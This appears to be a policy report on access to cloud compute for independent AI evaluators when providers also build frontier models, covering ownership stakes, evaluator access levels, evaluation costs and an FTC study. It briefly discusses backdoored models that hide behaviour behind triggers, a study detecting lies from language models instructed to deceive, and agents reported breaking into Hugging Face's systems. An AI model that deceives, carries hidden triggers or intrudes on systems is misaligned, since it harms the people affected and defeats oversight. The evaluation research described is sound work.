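# Access to computing power for independent AI evaluators when cloud companies also build frontier models

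## Who supplies computing power, who builds models and who tests them

Advanced AI models run on specialised chips that most organisations cannot afford to own in large numbers, so they rent them. The largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also build AI models or own shares in companies that do. Independent evaluators are people or bodies outside a developer that test its models and can publish results the developer dislikes. They may have to rent chips from a company with an interest in those results. Academic safety researchers and smaller AI developers may depend on the same providers. The worry is that a provider could refuse to serve any of these groups, overcharge them or make them wait longer than other customers. One proposed remedy is to reserve part of the capacity for them.

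### Compute and the chain that supplies it

People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in accelerator-hours (one chip running for one hour) or, when they only use a finished model, in queries sent to it. An accelerator is a chip built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or Amazon's Trainium. It does many calculations at once, so it suits AI models far better than a laptop's general-purpose processor does.

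To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Developers also spend heavily on experiments that never become products. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the split between research and inference in 2025 was roughly even, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns and who uses the world's AI chips.

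The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a 2025 background paper for competition authorities, traces the AI supply chain from chips to models. Nvidia designs chips and has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI, but it has no factories of its own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators relied on its technology. The most advanced chip factories depend on printing machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Data-centre operators install thousands of chips and add power, cooling and a network fast enough for them to work together. Cloud providers rent out these systems, on demand or under contracts lasting years. Developers use them to train models, then sell access to the models, often through the same cloud provider's online marketplace.

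A shortage can start at any point in this chain. A cloud provider with too few chips for all its customers may be waiting for Nvidia to deliver more.

### Which cloud providers build models

Google is the clearest example of an integrated provider, a cloud company that also builds frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time). It designs its own AI accelerators, called TPUs, runs a public cloud and owns Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google has bought more AI compute than anyone else, around a quarter of all that chipmakers have sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs.

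Amazon and Microsoft each have an in-house laboratory that trains large models (Amazon's are called Nova), but it is doubtful that either company's own models are at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, an early 2026 guide to its estimates, rates both laboratories well behind those of Google and Meta. The two companies' strongest ties to frontier development are through Anthropic and OpenAI.

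Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, has close financial ties to the companies that supply its computing power. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also owns notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it can convert only while it holds 12% or less. Microsoft bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Anthropic in turn must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the equivalent commitment to Microsoft at $44.9 billion.

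Microsoft is OpenAI's main backer among the cloud companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft said it held roughly 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI also rents computing power from Oracle, under a contract that the OECD paper puts at $300 billion. Amazon has signed a cloud deal with OpenAI and agreed to invest billions in it, according to Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's study of such partnerships.

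Several other companies own large clusters of accelerators. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, builds the Grok models and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic uses the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 sites. Meta builds models but has no cloud division, and it rents some capacity from Google and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Oracle mostly rents its accelerators out, and renting out accelerators is nearly all that CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda do.

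These specialist firms matter to outsiders who distrust the big three, because the firms have no frontier models of their own to protect. But they still have industry ties. Nvidia, for example, has invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032.

### Ownership, stakes and supply contracts

"Integration" covers several relationships that give a supplier different powers. Under full ownership, as at Google, the same managers decide how many chips go to the company's own laboratory and how many to paying customers, and the company keeps all the revenue from its models.

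A minority shareholder bears only a fraction of a company's gains and losses. If Anthropic's market value falls by a dollar, Amazon loses about 15 cents on its shares. Amazon and Google also cannot outvote Anthropic's management, because their shares carry no vote and the seven founders keep control through a single special share. Their stakes give them a reason to want Anthropic to do well, but much less say over what it does.

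A long-term supply contract gives the supplier revenue but no share of the developer's profits. The supplier's leverage depends on the terms, above all on how easily it can leave. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that two agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. At full delivery, the agreements are worth about $37 billion a year, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average roughly $16.5 billion a year over the life of that contract. Actual payments to Google may vary from year to year and exceed the minimum. Still, SpaceX, a direct competitor that can leave on three months' notice, may soon be one of Anthropic's largest sources of compute.

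In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that they may put their own compute needs first, or those of other developers in which they have invested. Lawyers write such passages to cover whatever might go wrong, so the warning is not evidence that any provider has done this. It does show that a company with some of the largest compute contracts in the world considers the risk real enough to disclose. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres.

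### Shares of the cloud market and shares of the chips

Claims that a few firms control compute usually rest on cloud market shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures published in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61% was slightly less than the 63% that *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) reported a year earlier.

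| Company | Share of cloud spending, Q3 2026 | Models of its own | Ties to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | Nova | Owns 14.6% of Anthropic; supplies Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Microsoft | 19% | In-house models | Owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic; supplies both |
| Google | 16% | Gemini | Owns 13.4% of Anthropic; supplies Anthropic and Meta |
| Oracle | 4% | No frontier model | Supplies OpenAI |
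| SpaceX | 3% | Grok | Supplies Anthropic and Google |
| CoreWeave | 2% | No frontier model | Supplies OpenAI and Meta |

These percentages measure what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure of every kind, including storage, databases and ordinary servers, so they do not show each company's share of accelerators. For example, the ranking gives Anthropic 2% of the market, although it owns very little of the hardware it uses, while Meta, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, is not among the leaders.

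Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting every accelerator into a number of Nvidia H100 chips according to its peak speed. The cloud market, by contrast, has become slightly less concentrated. The share of compute that a tenant could rent from these five companies is smaller than 71%, because Meta rents out none of its chips and Google needs many of its own for search, advertising and Gemini.

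Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 show OpenAI using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI arm 0.6 million. The uncertainty is wide, and the true figure for DeepMind could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI notes that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic was growing. A great deal of capacity was therefore used for something other than frontier development, but it is less clear whether an outsider could have rented any of it at short notice and at an affordable price.

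### Three groups of users

Independent evaluators test models that others have built. For example, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well frontier models carry out long tasks on their own and publishes the results. Much of its work is running other companies' models, so it needs the developers' consent as well as chips. In future, some evaluators may work inside the developers. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic is willing to accept such "embedded evaluators".

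Academic safety researchers want to know why models behave as they do and how to make them safer. David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston, for instance, studies the computations inside a language model as it produces an answer. A chat window shows only the answer, so this research needs a copy of the model, or some other access to its internal computations, and accelerators to run it on.

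Rival developers build models that compete with the cloud provider's own. Anthropic, for example, rents nearly all its compute, as OpenAI does. Kahn reports that Anthropic's future cloud purchases total at least $475 billion, a scale no evaluator or university could approach. Non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI are much smaller customers, and Jing names them among those that would suffer if suppliers favoured the companies they had invested in. Losing their business would matter far less to a provider than losing Anthropic's.

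### The argument for reserving compute

The case for setting compute aside for outsiders rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders need substantial compute to test models, study them or build competing ones.
2. A few firms control most of that compute.
3. Those firms gain by withholding it.
4. Existing law does not stop them.
5. A reserved share would give outsiders access that they would otherwise lack.

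None of these premises is absurd, but one that holds for a rival developer may not hold for an auditor, because an auditor doesn't take customers from anyone.

The ownership figures largely support the second premise, provided that "control" does not mean that the owners act together. The third premise has much weaker support. Jing argues that a supplier with shares in some developers has a reason to serve them before their competitors, but the example is Nvidia, and Jing grants that no public evidence shows Nvidia doing so. SpaceX rents chips to two of its closest competitors, which is evidence against the view that owning a model is enough to make a company keep its chips from competitors.

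The OECD paper found that by late 2025 no authority had completed an enforcement case dealing directly with AI infrastructure, although the Federal Trade Commission's staff had studied the cloud partnerships and the European Commission had begun investigating the largest cloud providers. The lack of completed cases could reflect a gap in the law, but it could equally reflect a lack of violations. The fifth premise could be false even if the other four were true, because an evaluator with a thousand free accelerators still cannot test a model that its developer refuses to share.

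## What evaluators need: chips, model queries and access to internals

When people say that evaluators lack compute, they may mean that evaluators cannot get chips, cannot afford enough queries to a model, or cannot examine its internals. Different companies control the supply in each case, and getting more of one resource often doesn't relieve a shortage of another.

### Three kinds of access

An evaluator can rent AI chips by the hour from a cloud provider and run whatever it likes on them. It needs chips for its own experiments and for open-weight models, whose weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. With the weights and enough chips, an evaluator can run such a model, retrain it or examine its inner workings. Some tests of closed models also need chips, because they ask one model to train another. For example, METR's RE-Bench consists of seven AI research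 problems and allows up to eight hours on each, with one to six Nvidia H100 chips. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, estimates that one pass through all seven costs $140 to $840, assuming that an H100 costs $2.50 an hour.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and sells the model's answers. An evaluator sends text to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. The model runs on the developer's machines or on those of a cloud company. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than the average word. Developers sometimes give tokens away. METR says it has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

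Some tests require more than the model's answers. An evaluator may want to read or alter the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, or retrain the model on dangerous material to find out what it could do without its safety training. With a closed model, this work normally has to happen on the developer's or the host's systems, because anyone who took the weights away would have the whole model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper that Google supported, treats the developer's servers as a sensitive resource to which an outsider might need access, along with the model's internals and its training data.

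Rented chips cannot replace queries or internal access, because an auditor cannot run a model without its weights. A cloud provider that refused to rent chips to an auditor would therefore do little to stop the auditor from testing a closed model, unless the provider also built or hosted that model. Google could keep an auditor from testing Gemini by withholding access to the model, and the auditor could not solve this by renting chips from Oracle.

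A rival developer is in a different position, because chips are most of what it needs from a cloud provider.

### Levels of access and the compute behind them

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. One aim is to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

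At Access Level 1, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, evaluators have at least 20 business days to query the model, including versions without safety training, and read its outputs and written reasoning. Access Level 2, or grey-box access, adds log-probabilities (which show how likely each token was under the model), control over how the model selects tokens, and fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data). Access Level 3, or white-box access, adds the model's activations and its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the result. It also allows more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is clearly feasible for developers. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

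The levels differ in the compute they require. Black-box testing needs only tokens, though it may need a great many, because the evaluator learns about the model only by querying it repeatedly. Log-probabilities can sharply reduce the number of queries. If a model would pick the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 3% of the time, an evaluator with log-probabilities can read that rate off a single query, while an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 300 queries to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point. The saving is much smaller for long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens in a row. Fine-tuning and computing gradients take accelerator time on machines that hold the weights, so a developer that grants Level 2 or Level 3 access also has to supply some of its own compute.

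The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week at most, according to Charnock and colleagues. When the deadline is short, the speed of access matters as well as the total amount. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on the rate of queries can leave an evaluator with too few results to be statistically meaningful.

Charnock and colleagues mostly doubt that an evaluator can make up for shallow access with more testing. A backdoor, for instance, is hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could query the model for a very long time without finding the behaviour. But they accept that log-probabilities could partly compensate for a short deadline. They base their argument on earlier research and expert discussions, and did not measure the trade-off themselves.

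### Trading access against data and compute

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors need. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict. They varied three resources together: how far into the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it learned from, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained. They trained a new probe for each combination, repeated this 64 times with different random seeds, and scored the probes on cases held back from training.

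A level curve joins the combinations of access and queries that score equally well, like a contour line on a map. If the auditor can stay on the curve by adding queries when access is reduced, the two resources can substitute for each other. If the curve runs parallel to one resource's axis, adding more of that resource does not improve the score.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size in parameters | What helped most |
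|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Queries and probe size |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access to internals |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The models were simple yes-or-no classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had trained on synthetic data. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap is calculated from the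 model's outputs, which an auditor can see without that access.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the decision flips but the model looks about equally confident. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

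For the lie-detection task, the researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if a model under those instructions gave a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without them. The probe was not given the instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts.

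The lie-detection results come closest to showing how far more data can substitute for access to a model's internals. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92. On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer, although it did for Mistral's model, one of the four tested. Using 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer together raised the score to 0.98.

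Those scores are for the kinds of lies the probes were trained on. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lies. When a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra data often made results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the quirks of their training examples. An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well probes would work in practice.

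Goyal and colleagues use "compute" narrowly, to mean the size of the auditor's probe, which never exceeds 200,000 parameters. The largest language model they audited was 360,000 times bigger. Their measure leaves out the chips needed to run the audited models, although the lie-detection study involved running thousands of transcripts through models with up to 72 billion parameters. The finding that compute helped little with lies and manipulation therefore means only that a bigger probe helped little. We cannot infer from it whether an evaluator of frontier agents needs ten accelerators or ten thousand. The results also depend on the probe designs they tried, and a cleverer method might do better with the same resources.

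### What it costs to test an agent

Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. At each step the model usually has to process much of the earlier text again, so a single attempt can use millions of tokens.

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), or less than $2 an attempt. Their published logs cover 2.5 billion tokens, which implies a price of about $16 per million. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800, based on later data from the leaderboard.

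The cost of running a benchmark varies widely. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, and over $2,200 for SWE-bench Multimodal with the most expensive model. One pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 according to Hugging Face. Some safety tests cost much less than PaperBench. *Risky-Bench* (2026) reports about $1,500 for roughly 1,000 attempts by each of seven models, though its own prices and token counts imply something nearer $2,400.

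List prices are a poor guide to these bills. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, but only $0.50 per million for cached input, which is text the supplier has recently processed and can reuse. Agents reread the same material so often that this discount greatly reduces the bill. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that caching keeps the cost of a multi-step audit of one benchmark task below a dollar. The experiments in *DecisionBench* (2026) used 5.16 billion tokens across 11 models and cost $8,824, or about $1.70 per million.

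An evaluation can also cost little because the evaluator stopped it too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved the average score by about 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. The design called for each of the six models to attempt 398 tasks five times under each of two test conditions, for a total of 23,880 attempts.

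McFadyen works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The institute has found an even larger effect in hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. For the best recent models, this rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours when the token limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. An evaluator that could afford only the lower limit would have badly underestimated these models.

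Large token limits can be affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Longer tasks could cost much more, since AISI finds that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a human an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. According to The Decoder, METR allowed six models up to $10,000 per attempt at an AI research task.

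### A worked example

In an illustrative example, an evaluator writes 200 tasks to measure how often a model succeeds at a certain kind of task, and has the model try each one five times. Each attempt uses an average of 2 million tokens, at an average price of $10 per million tokens.

200 tasks × 5 attempts × 2 million tokens = 2 billion tokens

2,000 million tokens × $10 per million = $20,000

A different 200 tasks would have given a somewhat different success rate. The standard error measures this sampling error, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of independent tasks. To halve it, the evaluator needs about four times as many tasks, or 800, which would use 8 billion tokens and cost $80,000.

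Repeating the same tasks more often is a poor substitute. If there are *T* tasks with *k* attempts at each, the standard error of the success rate is

√(*B*/*T* + *W*/(*T* × *k*))

where *B* is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Suppose the success rate is 50% and *B* and *W* are both 0.125. The original design then has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. If the evaluator spends $80,000 on 20 attempts at each of the 200 tasks, the error falls only to 2.6 points. If it spends the same money on five attempts at each of 800 tasks, the error falls to 1.4 points. The catch is that somebody has to write another 600 good tasks, and skilled labour may well cost more than the tokens.

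The price per token matters as much as the evaluation's design. The lowest price below is close to the price in the DecisionBench experiments, and the highest is implied by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Price per million tokens | 200 tasks | 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| $10 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| $16 | $32,000 | $128,000 |

These are large sums for a university group or a small non-profit. Hugging Face argues that academics, journalists and even government institutes now run out of money before they meet technical obstacles, which seems plausible for models already on sale. But the sums are tiny for the industry: $80,000 is less than 0.001% of Anthropic's research computing bill for the first half of 2026. A modest grant could pay for an evaluation of this size without anyone having to reserve part of a data centre.

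Evaluators can also save money by choosing tasks of medium difficulty, which Hugging Face reports cuts the cost of ranking agents by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It recommends publishing full results so that others don't have to pay for the same tests again. However, an auditor whose job is to check a developer's own results would still need to run its own tests.

An evaluator with $80,000 could still miss its deadline if the developer limited its rate of queries. To get through 8 billion tokens in a week, it would have to process about 13,000 tokens per second, day and night. With four weeks, it would need to process about 3,300 per second.

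### Chips without a model, and a model without chips

An evaluator with unlimited free chips but no access to a closed model that is about to go on sale could still do useful work, such as running open-weight models, building better tests and training lie detectors like those of Goyal and colleagues. It could even train a large model of its own, but that model's behaviour would be weak evidence about the closed one. In the manipulation task, even probes given the closed model's predictions did no better than chance at any size. Goyal and colleagues also cite METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the main model involved, so more chips would not have helped them.

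Once the model goes on sale, an evaluator can buy queries like any other customer. But Charnock and colleagues note that safety filters on the public version may hide what the underlying model can do, and that any harm an earlier test might have prevented may already have happened.

If the developer instead grants full access but the evaluator has no accelerators, black-box testing is hardly affected, because the model runs on someone else's chips. The evaluator needs only ordinary servers to run the tasks, plus money or free tokens to query the model. Staff may be the tighter limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity delays METR's measurements of some new models and that METR may skip others. The shortage could be of people as much as of tokens.

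Evaluators studying a closed model's internals have little use for their own chips, because the weights stay on the developer's or host's machines. They need accelerator time on those machines as well as permission to read activations, so a developer could grant generous permissions and still prevent a thorough test by supplying too little compute. Academic researchers who have downloaded an open-weight model no longer depend on the developer for access, but they may lack the chips to run it.

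## Shortage, rationing and deliberate exclusion

A cloud provider may refuse a researcher's request for accelerators because it has too few to meet demand, or it may have chips to spare and refuse because of what the researcher plans to do with them. The refusal looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. New data centres would eventually end a shortage, but they would not make a provider accept a customer it did not want.

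### Four ways to divide scarce chips

A shortage occurs when customers want more accelerators at the current price than providers can supply. Suppose a provider has 1,000 accelerators available at $2.50 an hour and customers ask for 1,300. The provider then has to ration, which means deciding who goes without.

A cloud provider with fewer chips than its customers want can allocate them in four ways, alone or in combination. It can raise the price until enough customers drop out, or keep the price the same and make customers queue. It can favour customers who sign long contracts, which guarantee that expensive hardware will pay for itself. It can also ration by relationship, serving its own products first, then companies it has invested in, then long-standing customers.

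Any of these methods can shut out an evaluator without anyone intending it. An evaluator who wants 64 accelerators for two weeks needs 21,504 accelerator-hours, which cost about $54,000 at $2.50 an hour. If the provider will only sign three-year contracts, the evaluator has to pay for almost 1.7 million accelerator-hours. Even at half the hourly price, that comes to about $2.1 million, or 39 times as much. Very few evaluators could afford this contract, even though the provider offers the same one to every customer.

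In deliberate exclusion, by contrast, the provider turns away a buyer it could profitably have served, or gives that buyer worse terms, because the buyer competes with it or might publish something damaging. In principle, the test is whether the provider would have served an otherwise identical buyer who posed no threat.

Rationing by relationship is the hardest method to tell apart from exclusion. A provider that puts its own chatbot ahead of a rival's may do so because its chatbot earns more per chip, because it hopes to slow the rival down, or for both reasons at once. (Whether slowing the rival would repay the lost rent is a separate calculation.)

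### Evidence that would tell them apart

A shortage cannot explain why a provider refused a buyer if suitable chips sat unused at the time, but not every idle chip is suitable. Training a large model takes many chips on one fast network, so 500 idle chips scattered over ten sites are no use to a customer who needs 500 together. Providers also keep spare machines for breakdowns, and some chips sit idle because the customer who reserved them isn't using them. To rule out a shortage, an investigator would need records of which chips were free, where and at what hour.

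Idle chips can be evidence that a provider is deliberately excluding evaluators, but a full data centre doesn't rule this out. The provider could fill every machine with its own low-value jobs and then truthfully report that it had no capacity left.

Comparing similar buyers avoids that problem. An investigator could look for pairs of customers who requested the same chips, in the same quantity, for the same period and in the same week, where only one of the two competes with the provider. If competing made no difference, the competitor would wait longer in about half the pairs. In a study of ten pairs, the competitor would then wait longer in all ten about 0.1% of the time, and in at least eight about 5% of the time. Good pairs are hard to find because buyers may differ in other ways. A start-up that competes with Gemini may also have less money than a bank that wants the same chips, and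 a provider can reasonably prefer the customer who is more likely to pay.

An internal message that states a motive could settle the matter without any statistics, but most messages are probably more ambiguous. An instruction to protect Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could mean keeping it fast for paying customers or keeping its rivals slow. Executives who know the law will also avoid writing down that they want to slow rivals, so the absence of such a message is weak evidence that they had no such intent.

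An outsider can rarely use any of these tests, because the provider holds the records. A competition authority can demand them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used a legal power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The resulting staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

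The FTC required the companies to hand over their contracts and explain why they had made the deals. It also required papers written for senior managers since January 2022 about the companies' willingness to supply cloud services to other companies, including any limits on supply. These papers could reveal a motive for such limits. The companies supplied information until September 2024, so the study covers a period when the industry was much smaller.

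All three partnerships tied investment to cloud spending. According to press reports that FTC staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and both commitments are now far larger. One provider noted internally that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money.

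The partners also got discounts, some much larger than certain discounts the providers advertised. Advertised discounts could themselves be large, such as Google's offer of around 56% off some GPU services over three years. FTC staff did not study the private discounts that other large customers had negotiated, so they could not tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic paid less because the providers had invested in them or because they bought so much.

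Exclusivity mostly restricted the developers. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and confirmed this in 2023, though it has since signed deals with Oracle and Amazon. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the provider's cloud. Terms like these keep a developer from using other providers, but they do not take chips away from anyone else. The supercomputer that Microsoft announced in 2020 did take chips away from others, at least for a while, because Microsoft built it exclusively for OpenAI. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly known machines in the world.

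The study's most useful evidence about outsiders comes from two internal documents. In one, a provider complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" on steep discounts, and that this was driving them to hoard. The FTC redacted the details, but a customer with a discounted reservation has good reason to keep it during a shortage, even when it has no work to run, because it might not get the chips back. Hoarding makes the shortage worse because the provider cannot rent the idle chips to anyone else.

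In the other document, from 2023, a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts, to train or adjust their models, and could not commit to long contracts. Rationing by length of commitment would affect an evaluator in much the same way. At the time, developers told reporters of waits of several months, and one said it was "literally not possible" to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. FTC staff did not know whether the provider's ability to serve start-ups had changed since.

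In both documents the provider treats the shortage as a problem, which would be surprising if it planned to deprive competitors of computing power. But the FTC chose these excerpts from a much larger collection, and the published version doesn't name the provider that wrote them.

FTC staff drew no conclusion about harm to competition and did not find that anyone had broken the law. They wrote that a provider "might consider limiting" other developers' access to compute, and that the effect would depend on the available substitutes and on competition among providers and developers. They described a proper analysis, which would have needed evidence from companies outside the study, as beyond their scope.

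Even this cautious passage divided the commissioners. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Andrew Ferguson, welcomed the description of the partnerships but dissented from the chapter on their possible effects, which contains the concern about compute. She endorsed objections that Ferguson had set out separately rather than arguing against the chapter point by point. She also suggested future study of whether contracts between these companies might restrict free speech. The dissent is a reason not to treat the chapter as the agreed view of the Commission, but it contains no evidence that start-ups could get the chips they wanted.

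### Microsoft's own products and its cloud customers

Cloud providers were already telling investors about the shortage in 2024, when Microsoft said it was "constrained on AI capacity" and Amazon said nearly every provider had less capacity than it could sell. By early 2026, Microsoft was also explaining who got capacity first.

On Microsoft's earnings call of 28 January 2026, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that the company first met growing demand for its own Copilot products for office work and programming, then the needs of research and development. Azure, the cloud service it rents to outsiders, got "the remainder". Azure's revenue in the last three months of 2025 was 39% higher than a year earlier. Hood said that if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, growth "would have been over 40". Fortune (2026) reported this as "well above"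 39%, which is a stronger claim than Hood made.

Hood's remark shows that Microsoft kept new chips back from its cloud customers, but we cannot work out from it how many. Growth of 40% instead of 39% would have meant only 0.7% more revenue for Azure that quarter, but that is a minimum. Many of the chips had been running for only a few weeks or months, so they had had little time to earn anything, and Azure's revenue also includes storage and ordinary servers.

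Satya Nadella, the chief executive, gave the reason on the same call. He said that while chips were short, Microsoft would divide them among its businesses to get the most long-term value overall, rather than maximise any one business, and that a new Copilot subscriber mattered as much as a new Azure customer. In October 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, he had told analysts that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run, and that he felt better the day after each decision to turn some business down.

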